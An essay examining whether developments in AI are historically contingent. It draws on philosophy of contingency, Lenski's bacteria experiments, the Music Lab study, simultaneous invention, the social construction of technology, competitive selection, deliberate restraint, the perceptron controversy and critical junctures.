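An outcome is contingent if a small change in earlier events could easily have made it different. AI laboratories' use of OpenAI's format for requests is contingent in this sense, because they would probably share another company's format if that company had launched the first popular chatbot. The leading laboratories' enormous computing contracts are probably not contingent, since every company that trains frontier models needs chips.

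In *Contingency from Braudel to Blumenberg*, Jackson (2026) found the word "contingency" or its derivatives in 86 articles in the 96 issues of the *American Historical Review* since 2000. Many historians use it to mean a mixture of accident and human will. Jackson points out that calling something contingent also implies a claim about what it depends on, and worries that historians neglect that claim.

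### Chance, unpredictability and path dependence

Ballinger's *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* (2008) lists eight uses of "contingency", some of which contradict each other. Chance is one of them, but an outcome can be contingent without it. An astronomer could in principle have calculated the course of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs long before it hit. The extinction was still contingent, because an asteroid on a slightly different course would have missed the Earth. A random process can also have an outcome that isn't contingent. In an urn where each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, every draw is random, but the share of red balls always approaches one half.

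Unpredictability often depends on who is making the prediction. Ballinger retells the story of a hunter who fires at a buck and misses because a breeze has just blown a branch into the bullet's path. The miss baffles the hunter, but someone who knew about the wind and the branch could have predicted it. How easily the shot could have hit doesn't depend on what either person knew.

Contingency is a property of outcomes, unlike path dependence, which is a property of processes. If Cowan is right, the spread of light-water reactors was path dependent, but it may not have been very contingent. The American government had strong reasons for its early choice, so a small change in events would probably not have altered it. Some social scientists, including James Mahoney, use "path dependence" only for sequences that a contingent event set in motion, and the spread of these reactors might not meet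 that definition.

### Beatty's two senses

In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty distinguishes two senses of contingency that people often confuse. An outcome is contingent in the unpredictability sense if the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. It is contingent in the causal-dependence sense if a different starting point, or a different event along the way, would have led to a different outcome.

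An outcome can be contingent because it depends on the starting conditions or because nobody can predict it, and one can be true without the other. A marble set down just to the left of a roof's ridge rolls into the front garden, while one set down a few centimetres to the right rolls into the back garden. The outcome depends on where the marble starts, but anybody who saw it there could predict the result. Nobody can predict the top card of a well-shuffled deck, but putting the deck in a different order before the shuffle would not have changed the odds.

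| Process | Predictable from the start? | Does the starting point matter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl | Yes | No |
| A marble rolls off a roof's ridge | Yes | Yes |
| Someone shuffles a deck and turns up the top card | No | No |
| Someone draws repeatedly from a Pólya urn | No | Yes |

The marble in the bowl is Beatty's example of an outcome that "carries no trace of its past". Whales do carry a trace of theirs. Like fish, they have no legs, but they still have small remnants of a pelvis inherited from four-legged ancestors.

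Beatty also combines the two senses. In a contingent sequence, earlier events are necessary, or nearly necessary, for the outcome but do not guarantee it. For example, the publication of the Transformer in 2017 may have been necessary for ChatGPT as OpenAI released it in 2022, but nothing in 2017 guaranteed that OpenAI would release a chatbot.

Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, points out that calling an outcome unpredictable may mean only that a particular set of causes is not enough to explain it, not that the world itself is random. For example, Anthropic's rise past OpenAI suggests that spending on compute does not determine which laboratory earns the most, but someone who accepts this can still believe that a complete list of causes would.

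### Contingency as a matter of degree

In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposes that an outcome is more contingent, and less necessary, the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. On this account, a necessary outcome still has causes, but many different starting points would have led to it. Her later chapter *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009) describes necessity and contingency as degrees of stability.

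In Arthur's model of competing technologies, the winner is more contingent on individual customers when a smaller lead is enough for lock-in. Replacing one customer who prefers A with one who prefers B lowers A's chance of winning by 20 percentage points if lock-in requires a lead of five customers, but by only five points if it requires a lead of 20.

The philosopher Ian Hacking asked readers to rate from one to five how contingent they thought science was. Martin objects that two people could both answer "three" and mean different things. One might think that scientists could have asked different questions, and the other that they could have chosen differently between theories that fit the same evidence. This is a good objection to rating all of science, or all of AI, on a single scale. It is weaker when both the outcome and the change are specified, as in Arthur's market.

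### Gould's tape

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made contingency a major topic in biology with his book *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape to an earlier point, erasing everything after it, and letting it run again. He expected a radically different result each time and doubted that anything like human beings would evolve again.

Gould was thinking of the strange animals in the Burgess Shale, a Cambrian fossil bed over 500 million years old. Most of those lineages died out. One survivor was *Pikaia*, a small creature that may have been an ancestor of all vertebrates. Gould thought survival had been something like a lottery, so in another run *Pikaia* might have disappeared and a now-extinct group flourished.

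Gould described his thought experiment of replaying life's tape inconsistently. Sometimes the tape restarts from exactly the same point, and sometimes someone first makes a slight change. Beatty explains why this matters in a later essay, also called *Replaying Life's Tape*. Rewinding to the die-off and making *Pikaia* extinct may show how much later life depended on it, but not whether it was lucky to survive. Testing that would mean restarting the tape many times from before the die-off, changing nothing, and counting how often *Pikaia* survived. Similarly, imagining OpenAI without Sam Altman after November 2023 might show how much his return mattered, but not how close he came to not returning.

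Gould's best-known opponent, Simon Conway Morris, argued that natural selection repeatedly produces the same few solutions. Lizards called anoles on the large Caribbean islands of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico support his view. On each island, the species that live on twigs have short legs, and the species that live on tree trunks and the ground have long ones. In 1998 the biologist Jonathan Losos and his colleagues showed that the twig lizards of one island are almost never close relatives of those on another, so each island had evolved its own set of similar types. But nobody has a full record of how the lizards evolved or can rerun their evolution.

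### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988, a year before Gould's book appeared, Richard Lenski began a small version of the experiment that Gould said biologists could not carry out. He started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, someone in the laboratory moves 1 percent of each population into fresh broth, where it multiplies a hundredfold in nearly seven generations. The team freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. The experiment has passed 75,000 generations, according to *Bacterial evolution during human infection*.

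*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that all twelve populations came to grow faster and have larger cells. Most also reached very similar fitness, measured by how well the bacteria compete in that broth. Many of the same genes mutated in several populations, but the exact DNA changes were rarely the same. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and the twelve also varied considerably in how well they grew on other foods.

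The broth contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take in iron, but *E. coli* normally cannot feed on it when oxygen is present. In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, one flask was much cloudier than the other eleven because its bacteria had evolved the ability to eat citrate. The broth held about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose, the intended food. The designers of the recipe had added that much in 1950 for a technique involving penicillin, and later laboratories kept using the recipe.

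The population might have had a very rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or earlier mutations might have prepared it to evolve citrate use. Zachary Blount tested this by reviving bacteria from different points in the population's past and letting them evolve again. If only one rare mutation was necessary, citrate use should have been as likely to evolve from old samples as from recent ones. *Replaying Evolution* (Blount, 2017, American Scientist) reports that it evolved again 17 times in more than 40 trillion cells, always from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. Seventeen is a small number, but Blount also found that later bacteria gained the ability through mutation at much higher rates than the ancestor.

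Later work suggests that the bacteria did not steadily accumulate the necessary steps. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential* (2018), Leon, D'Alton and colleagues gave strains from different dates the mutation that first allows weak growth on citrate. It may have raised the original ancestor's fitness by about 1 percent, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were far more beneficial at that stage, so bacteria with only the citrate mutation would have lost out to competitors. The mutation was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains, and in five of them it lowered fitness by more than 20 percent. It became useful again only after further mutations, when competition had slowed enough for a small advantage to survive.

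Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, deny that the case shows contingency. When they made citrate the only food, *E. coli* evolved to use it within 100 generations. When they kept glucose in the broth but transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily, the change took one or two weeks. They also blame Lenski's choice of strain, which has a defective gene that makes it harder to use citrate fully. They think the bacteria in all twelve flasks would probably have changed quickly if he had used another common strain. This is good evidence that the difficulty of evolving citrate use depended on the conditions and the strain, but it does not explain why, under Lenski's conditions, the same mutation helped some descendants of his strain and crippled others. If Minnich and Hovde are right about the strain, citrate use was also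 contingent on a choice Lenski made before the experiment began.

Replays can also show that a surprising result was not luck. In another of Lenski's populations, one lineage eventually beat a rival that had been fitter early on. When researchers reran the competition, the initially less fit lineage tended to win again, because it was more likely to produce very beneficial mutations.

In some experiments, selection largely erased the effects of history. Researchers took bacteria from all twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and gave them a different sugar, maltose. At first the populations varied greatly in how well they grew on it, but after 1,000 generations they grew almost equally well. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 similar studies. Populations in the same experiment usually evolved in the same broad direction, but they differed more in particular traits and genes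 than in overall fitness. Populations that had evolved apart for longer were also less likely to converge.

An end result can depend on earlier steps without varying. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency* counts a mutation as contingent if its benefit depends significantly on earlier mutations. If nearly every population acquires those earlier mutations, nearly every population can acquire the later one too. The later mutation is then contingent in Beatty's causal-dependence sense but quite predictable.

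### Eight separate music charts

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts and the mathematician Peter Dodds reran the history of a small market. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

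The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to see only the names of the bands and songs. The rest joined one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so each world produced its own chart from the same songs and the same kind of audience. In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

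The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has an equal share of downloads and close to 1 when a single song has nearly all of them. They measured unpredictability by averaging the differences in each song's share between every pair of worlds. If a song got 2, 4 and 8 percent of downloads in three worlds, the differences would be 2, 4 and 6 points, and the average would be 4. Some differences would arise even among people who chose independently, so the researchers repeatedly split the independent group in half at random and compared the halves.

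Both measures were higher when people could see what others had chosen, and higher still with the ranked list. All eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group in both versions. The worlds had the same songs and equivalent audiences but produced different charts, so knowing more about the songs or the audience could not have removed the unpredictability.

Quality still affected how well a song did. The researchers defined quality as a song's popularity in the independent group, so it reflected the tastes of these particular visitors. The best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for the others. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank, while the best songs varied most in market share, because a song could stay near the top of the chart with a modest lead or a huge one.

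Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets than in their experiment, since advertising and reviews add to it. The songs in the experiment also could not change, whereas a real band that did badly at first could write better ones. Similarly, Meta followed a disappointing Llama model with a better one, Muse Spark.

### From bacteria and songs to AI

Broad features repeated more reliably than details in Lenski's flasks. To some extent this has to be true, because two populations with exactly the same genes will be equally fit in the same broth, but equally fit populations can have different genes. The experiments show how large the difference in repeatability can be, since the populations had nearly equal fitness but hardly any mutations in common. An exception to the broad pattern can also be important. The bacteria that ate citrate became several times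 as numerous as before.

The Music Lab experiment suggests that quality limits how much luck affects popularity. A very poor model would be unlikely to lead the AI market however early it appeared. But people who compare the leading models barely prefer one to another, so luck could strongly affect which becomes most popular.

Applying these results to AI requires care. AI has only one history, so nobody can count how often OpenAI would have released the first mass-market chatbot if that history were replayed. The fact that it did so once is compatible with it doing so in nine replays out of ten, or in only one. Success can also look inevitable afterwards. Anyone who saw just one Music Lab world would have seen many people agree on the top song, with no sign that listeners in another world preferred a different one.

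AI also has few important actors. Sterelny (2016), in *Contingency and History*, identifies command-and-control institutions as an important source of contingency in human history, while processes that involve whole populations under stable institutions make its course more robust. A frontier laboratory is much closer to a command-and-control institution, because one chief executive can redirect billions of dollars, while the millions of customers choosing between its products are closer to a population-wide process. Decisions about what to build and release may therefore be more contingent than overall demand for AI, although the Music Lab experiments show that large crowds can also be unpredictable when people follow one another.

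Unlike bacteria, people can plan. Natural selection could not preserve a mutation for its future use in eating citrate 10,000 generations later, whereas Google could pay for years of work on its own chips because it expected them to be useful eventually. Planning makes success depend less on a lucky series of steps that are each immediately useful. It can also make a shared mistake more likely if everyone has the same forecast.

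Copying also has mixed effects. Lenski's twelve populations never exchanged genes, so eleven of them gained nothing from the discovery in the twelfth. AI laboratories copied OpenAI's reasoning models within months, so it matters less which laboratory has an idea first. But visitors to the Music Lab also copied one another, and that made the winner less predictable. Copying probably makes the general capabilities of frontier models less contingent and conventions such as request formats more contingent. Competition between companies may have some of the same effects as natural selection in the flasks, but Blount and colleagues think natural selection has no clear equivalent in human history.

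### The level of description

The same history can look contingent or inevitable, depending on how precisely someone describes the outcome. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both evolved to live on grubs they dig out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its fingers. In an example from science, Martin says that if the Bragg family, who pioneered X-ray crystallography, had gone into sheep shearing instead, the story of how scientists discovered the structure of DNA would have been quite different. People who think scientific results are inevitable can accept this, because they are talking about the structure and not about who found it.

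Which company released the first mass-market AI chatbot was probably very contingent. Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 and chose not to release it, so a different decision by a few people might have made it first. It is much less likely that a small change would have kept every rich technology company out of AI.

The choice of model design falls somewhere in between. Hybrids that use far less attention have matched or beaten pure Transformers of moderate size, so the 2017 design may not have been the only one that could succeed. A broader description, such as "a network that many processors can train in parallel", covers both designs, and it is harder to imagine the field doing without such a network. The narrow description makes AI's development look more contingent than the broad one does, so people can support either view by choosing the description that suits it, even if they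 agree on the facts. Which description is more useful depends on why someone is asking. An investor may care mainly about the company, while a government worried about cyberattacks may care more about when any company will have a model capable of them.

The broadest version of the question is whether capable models would have arrived at all. Anyone answering it needs to specify a date, because a small change is more likely to have delayed them by two years than by fifty, and to list their assumptions. Hacking warned, in Martin's account, that a claim of inevitability becomes trivial if it assumes scientists with the same questions, instruments and beliefs. Someone who says that capable language models were inevitable, given cheap parallel chips, a web full of text and companies willing to spend billions, has already assumed most of what needs explaining. Without those assumptions, they also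 have to explain why the chips would have existed, since video game players paid for the early ones.

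## Whether technology follows a fixed course

Long before language models existed, historians and sociologists were arguing about whether technologies are bound to appear. Determinists think inventions arrive once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, whoever is working on them. Social constructionists think the outcome depends on which groups get what they want. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed that people do choose, but that rivalry between states and companies removes most of the choices that leave them weaker. People have also held back technologies they could have profited from, which is hard to reconcile with the view that useful inventions are unstoppable.

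### Simultaneous invention

The determinists' best evidence is that people working independently often invent the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on February 14, 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable if the preconditions are in place. At least six men, for instance, claimed to be the first to put an electric motor on a railway. It is hard to imagine that nobody would have combined railways and electric motors once both existed.

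The sociologist Robert Merton called independent discoveries of the same thing "multiples" and had collected more than 260 cases by 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his proposal that all discoveries are multiples in principle. If only one person is on record, he thought, the others probably gave up when they heard the news. He also argued that scientists worry so much about being first that they must believe somebody is close behind, which the historian Brooke considers fairly plausible. But the theory is very hard to refute, because a discovery with only one finder doesn't count against it.

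Merton attached conditions to the claim that discoveries are inevitable. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, points out that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many people tried and failed. He warned that if a funding agency gave only one grant per problem to avoid duplication, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He also thought one genius could do the work of many lesser scientists. According to Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, Lord Kelvin took part in 30 known multiples, and it took many other people to make the same 30 discoveries.

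A list of inventions made by more than one person cannot show how common such cases are, so Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, started with a general timeline of important inventions and examined the 190 or so from 1800 to 1970. He found that for 105 of them, more than one person had made a serious attempt or at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. In 72 cases, more than one person succeeded or came close.

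The rate is far lower for ordinary research. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy estimates from several studies that other scientists simultaneously make about 2 to 3 percent of the discoveries reported in academic papers. If a scientist abandons an idea and there is a 3 percent chance each year that someone else will publish it, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 0.97^20, or 54 percent. If the idea is obviously important and the yearly chance is 10 percent, the chance that it is still unpublished falls to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that central discoveries are robust to one scientist abandoning them, but more minor ones are not. He thinks the discoveries most easily lost are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

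War and secrecy have provided rough tests by separating researchers. During the First World War, scientists on each side saw little of the other side's work, and the topics of their papers drifted further apart every year. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on it. But Clancy also notes that the arrival of Soviet mathematics did not obviously transform the field, as we would expect if each side had missed most of the other's important results.

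Kelly emphasizes a pattern that the psychologist Dean Simonton found in 1,546 cases. The numbers of discoveries with two finders, three finders and so on roughly follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern of rare events that happen independently. Kelly infers that who finds what is close to random, so inventors are interchangeable. But a Poisson distribution implies that some discoveries have no finder at all. If the average is one finder per discovery, 37 percent have none, 37 percent have one and 26 percent have two or more. Missed discoveries would then outnumber multiples. Nobody can count missed discoveries to check this, but the pattern does not support the idea that everything discoverable gets discovered on time.

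Progress in AI may be steady even if most of the discoveries behind it are accidental. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that training efficiency improves about threefold a year, and attributes this largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the Transformer. Any one of these changes might have gone undiscovered for years, but a laboratory that missed one could still use the others.

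### Whether near-copies count

When several people invent something independently, this is evidence of inevitability only if they invented the same thing. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), the law professor Lemley argues that Edison did not invent the light bulb but found a better filament, a bamboo fibre, for the bulb of his rivals Sawyer and Man. John Howells and Ron Katznelson replied in *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011) that none of the examples they had examined was nearly simultaneous. Lemley rejected their critique. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) objects more simply that Lemley treats rival inventors as interchangeable when their inventions differed. A bulb with a good filament and a bulb with a bad one are quite different inventions to someone who wants to light a house.

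Potter had to decide whether to count similar cases as multiples. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs made one, but he almost certainly could not have built one that worked with the materials of the time. Potter counted this as a multiple, which is reasonable if the question is whether someone else would have had the idea, but it is much weaker evidence of when anyone would have had a transistor. He excluded Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber because Hancock apparently began work on it only after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

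The periodic table is a stronger example of simultaneous discovery. At least six people discovered it within seven years, according to *The discovery of the periodic table as a case of simultaneous discovery* (Scerri, 2015). They could do so because a conference in 1860 had given chemists a consistent set of atomic weights. Émile Béguyer de Chancourtois wound the elements round a cylinder, sixteen to a turn, while Gustavus Hinrichs arranged them like the spokes of a wheel. The two designs look very different, but both show that similar properties recur as atomic weight increases. The discoveries varied in influence. De Chancourtois's publisher left out his diagram, and hardly anyone noticed the article.

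Sometimes the differences have very large consequences. Kelly describes a study by the physicist Spencer Weart of six teams that worked on nuclear energy around the Second World War, cut off from one another by secrecy. All six derived the same formula for a chain reaction, but four treated it as mere theory. The other two used it in their experiments, and one of those built the bomb. It looks inevitable that someone would find the formula, but much less inevitable which country would use it first.

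### The bicycle

Social constructionists object to treating an invention as one thing that several people might find. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out an alternative in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), using the bicycle as their main example. In the 1870s the leading design had a huge front wheel. Athletic young men admired it because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Many women and older men saw it as a machine that threw riders over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker say the design was in effect a different machine for each group, which they call interpretive flexibility.

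Makers responded with tricycles, smaller front wheels and saddles set further back. It took about two decades for the low bicycle with a chain and air-filled tyres to become the standard. Pinch and Bijker call this settling of the argument closure. The air tyre shows how this could happen. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists did not regard as a problem, and many people thought it looked ridiculous. Then cyclists began winning races on it, and racers adopted it because they wanted the extra speed.

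Pinch and Bijker reject the explanation that the low bicycle won because it was better. While the groups still disagreed about what a bicycle was for, they had no common standard for judging which design was best. Historians who judge the earlier machines by the standard that eventually won are assuming the outcome they are trying to explain. Pinch and Bijker therefore want failed designs to be given the same kind of explanation as successful ones.

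This is a good warning about hindsight, but it underrates the mechanics, which determined how many of the cyclists' wants one machine could satisfy, though not what they wanted. On a high-wheeler the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so the only way to travel further with each turn was a bigger wheel. A 54-inch wheel covers about 14 feet per turn of the pedals. With a chain geared two to one, a 27-inch wheel covers the same distance and the rider sits close to the ground. With good chains, cyclists no longer had to choose between speed and safety, and the new design did well by the racers' own standard of speed.

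In *SCOT: Does It Answer?* (2002), the historian Nick Clayton also disputed the facts, arguing that Pinch and Bijker had relied on poor secondary histories of the bicycle. The political theorist Langdon Winner worried instead that a method that starts from the groups taking part in an argument will miss people who have no say in it.

Rankings of language models raise the same issue as the bicycle. A model's place in a benchmark index depends on which tasks somebody chose to include, and programmers, lonely people and intelligence agencies want different things from a model. If a laboratory wins because its model writes the best software, it had the best model by a standard that its paying customers helped to set.

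### Selection by competition

Dafoe (2015) argues in *On Technological Determinism* that both camps can be right at different scales. In individual cases, people argue, misjudge and choose, but across many societies and long periods, military and economic competition removes the choices that leave people poorer or weaker. This process resembles natural selection. People try different technologies and ways of organising themselves, and some of these make a state or company stronger. The stronger states and companies then grow, take over their rivals or frighten them into copying, so the overall result can happen without anyone wanting it.

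MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2024) apply this to governments in *Anarchy as Architect*. States have no authority above them to keep the peace, so they must compete, and technology affects which ways of organizing a state compete best. For example, a state that needs millions of willing soldiers and skilled workers has a reason to give them rights. If machines could fight and work in their place, the state would have less reason to do so, whatever its citizens preferred.

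The filter works faster when the advantage is larger. If one economy grows about 2 percent a year faster than another, it takes 35 years to double its relative size. At 20 percent, it takes about four. A choice that makes a laboratory grow 2 percent a year more slowly than its rivals could therefore last for a generation, while one that slows it by 20 percent a year could ruin it before it releases two more models.

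The filter should also be weak where rivals can't reach one another. Japan's rulers restricted firearms after its civil wars ended in the early seventeenth century. Historians disagree about how far the country really gave them up, but no foreign power seriously tested the policy until American warships arrived in 1853. Within a few decades Japan had a modern army. Rivals can also keep a choice that puts them at a disadvantage if they can agree to it and check that everyone complies. An organisation can do the same if it has money to spare, as Google had for its own chips. Competition also doesn't tend to remove a choice that hardly affects wealth or strength, such as what a laboratory calls its models.

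Strong competition does not always lead to one particular result, because it can entrench whichever standard came first, as it did with railway gauges. Dafoe's argument is therefore much more convincing for a capability that gives an advantage by itself, such as finding flaws in a rival's software, than for a standard that is valuable because others use it.

The argument from selection can also be circular, since anyone can call whatever survived competitive. A fair test requires some measure of strength other than survival. Selection also needs many trials, and three leading laboratories over a few years provide few. The laboratories partly make up for this by copying one another, which is faster than selection through bankruptcy.

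### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts collected examples of restraint in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), and the group has since studied several of them more closely as "resisted technological temptations". In one of Grace's examples, American regulators barred human trials of a vaccine against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The table lists this case and others that people often cite, with reasons why restraint may have been easier than it would be for frontier AI.

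| Technology | Restraint | Why it may have been easier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strep A vaccine | The United States barred human trials for decades | Most deaths were in poor countries, so companies expected little profit |
| Human cloning | Many countries ban it | It offers almost no military or commercial advantage |
| Genetically modified crops | European farmers grow very few | Europe can import food and feed from countries that grow them |
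| Nuclear power | Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 | Germany had other sources of electricity |
| Biological weapons | A treaty of 1972 bans them | Many officers doubted that they were useful in battle |

These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is useful as soon as they can. Ordinary regulators and a hostile public were enough to produce some of the restraint without a treaty. But the restraint was often confined to particular countries. China kept building reactors after Germany had decided to close its own, and farmers in the United States and Brazil grow modified crops on a vast scale. Biological weapons are the closest of these cases to a military race, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty against them but secretly ran a huge weapons programme.

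Frontier AI is harder to restrain in most respects, because it already earns its developers a great deal of money and governments expect it to give them a military advantage. Restraint is easier, however, in that only a few companies can train frontier models, and they need enormous data centres full of chips that nearly all come from one manufacturer, TSMC. These data centres are much harder to hide than a vaccine trial or germ laboratory. Holding back one dangerous use may also be more realistic than holding back the whole technology. The ban on biological weapons, for example, did not extend to the rest of biology.

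Grace's list has the same weakness as Ogburn and Thomas's. She looked for cases of restraint, as they looked for coincidences, so neither list can show how common such cases are. Grace's list does support Jedlička's complaint that forecasts of a gradual AI takeover leave out resistance. The two forecasts he examines most closely include only feedback that makes the danger grow.

### The perceptron

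Most AI researchers turned away from neural networks around 1970, yet nearly every frontier model today is one. In the late 1950s, with US Navy funding, the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced the perceptron, a simple network that adjusted its connections whenever it gave a wrong answer. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT preferred programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, and in 1969 they published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such networks could not do.

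A small example shows the kind of limit they meant. A single unit must output yes when exactly one of two squares is black, and no otherwise. It adds up a weight for each black square and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. With no black squares, the total is zero and the output must be no, so the threshold cannot be below zero. For one black square to produce a yes, each weight alone must exceed the threshold. But then the two weights together also exceed it, and the unit wrongly outputs yes when both squares are black.

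An extra layer solves this. One unit detects whether any square is black, another detects whether both are, and a third subtracts the second answer from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that their theorems did not rule out networks with more layers, but their intuitive judgement was that extending the work to such networks would be "sterile".

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, rejects the popular story that Minsky and Papert's proofs killed the field. Researchers already knew that simple perceptrons were limited, and some had moved to other work before the book appeared. In his account, the controversy closed because people accepted Minsky and Papert's broader, unproven judgement at a time when the Pentagon's research agency was funding symbolic AI at a few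 favoured universities. The historian Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No "First AI Winter"* (2023) that AI as a whole kept growing through the 1970s, so a general shortage of money can't explain why neural networks declined.

This fits social construction well. Two groups disagreed about what a thinking machine should be, and one of them won the argument before anyone had properly tested the alternative. But the account leaves out a real technical problem on the losing side, which was that nobody had a good way to train several layers. Rosenblatt had tried, and so had Bernard Widrow at Stanford, who turned to signal processing. Their units gave only yes or no answers, so a slight change to a weight usually left the answer the same and didn't show which direction of change would reduce the error. Units with smoothly varying outputs remove that difficulty, and a method called backpropagation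 can then calculate how much each weight contributed to an error.

The revival of neural networks fits determinism better. Paul Werbos described how to train networks by backpropagation in his 1974 thesis, and in the mid-1980s David Parker, Yann LeCun, and the group of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams arrived at similar methods. This is a multiple discovery of the kind Merton collected. The near-copy objection also applies, since few people noticed Werbos's version, while the 1986 paper by Rumelhart's group showed networks learning useful features and attracted many researchers. Clancy would also expect a gap of more than ten years between discoveries when hardly anyone is looking.

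Computing power limited neural networks in 1969, whatever researchers argued about them. Training AlexNet in 2012 took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. The fastest computer of 1969 could perform perhaps ten million a second, so it would have needed about 1,600 years. Much smaller networks were already useful by 1989, when LeCun and his colleagues trained one to read handwritten digits. A friendlier reception for neural networks in 1969 might therefore have brought the work of the 1980s forward by several years, but it would probably have had much less effect on the date of AlexNet, which depended on cheap graphics chips and millions of labelled pictures.

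The competitive filter that Dafoe describes was weak in 1969 and strong after 2012. In 1969, symbolic AI and neural networks both depended on a handful of government sponsors, so symbolic AI did not have to beat neural networks in any market. After AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid against one another for the three-person company that Hinton had formed with his students. But competition can select only from methods that already exist, so it does not explain why Hinton and a few others had stayed with an unfashionable method for decades, or why a Canadian research institute supported a small group of them from 2004.

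The history of deliberate restraint is least useful for understanding this case, because hardly anyone opposed neural networks as dangerous. Papert later admitted that he had felt some hostility and had wanted to keep money and effort from going into work that he and Minsky thought misguided. They had considerable success without any ban, partly because perceptrons in 1969 did little that anyone would pay for, so sponsors lost almost nothing by not funding them.

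## Critical junctures and how to test them

When AI's main sponsors turned away from neural networks around 1970, little stopped them from deciding differently. Political scientists call a period of such freedom a critical juncture. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines it as a relatively short time in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a lasting outcome. Laws, habits and organised interests normally restrict what politicians and executives can do. These restrictions loosen during a juncture, and the choice people make becomes a new restriction afterwards.

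The idea of critical junctures draws on the economics of lock-in but gives powerful people a larger role. Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers pick a side of the road more or less at random, until one side gets far enough ahead that everyone else follows. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that governments usually chose the side. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe.

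Anyone who claims that a period was critical has to name the institution it was critical for, because a week that transforms a company may barely change its industry. The period must also be short compared with how long its effects last. Capoccia and Kelemen would accept a decade as a juncture when explaining an outcome a century later, but not an outcome the next year.

Critical junctures differ from tipping points, where slow pressure finally causes a fast change. AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet competition looks more like a tipping point, since cheaper graphics chips and larger collections of labelled images had made such a success more likely every year.

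*What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer, 2009) separates two kinds of conditions that accounts of junctures often mix up. Permissive conditions loosen the usual constraints, making a choice possible. Productive conditions then lead different countries or organisations in different directions. The difference lasts only if something reinforces it after the juncture closes. For example, a scandal might make a legislature willing to regulate an industry, while the balance of parties determines which law it passes. Without an agency to enforce the law or companies that have adapted to it, the next legislature could easily repeal it.

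### Measuring a juncture

Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures of how critical a juncture was. The probability jump is how much more likely the outcome became, with extra weight if it ended up nearly certain. Temporal leverage is how long the effect lasted compared with the juncture itself. They combine the two in a formula:

Score = (P₂ − P₁) / (1 − ln P₂) × ln(T₂/T₁)

P₁ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₂ is its probability afterwards. T₁ is the length of the juncture, and T₂ is the time from its end to the outcome. The first part of the formula comes to 0.33 if a decision raises the probability from 10 to 60 percent, but only 0.05 if a later decision raises it from 90 to 95 percent. The logarithm of the times keeps events from getting enormous scores merely for being old.

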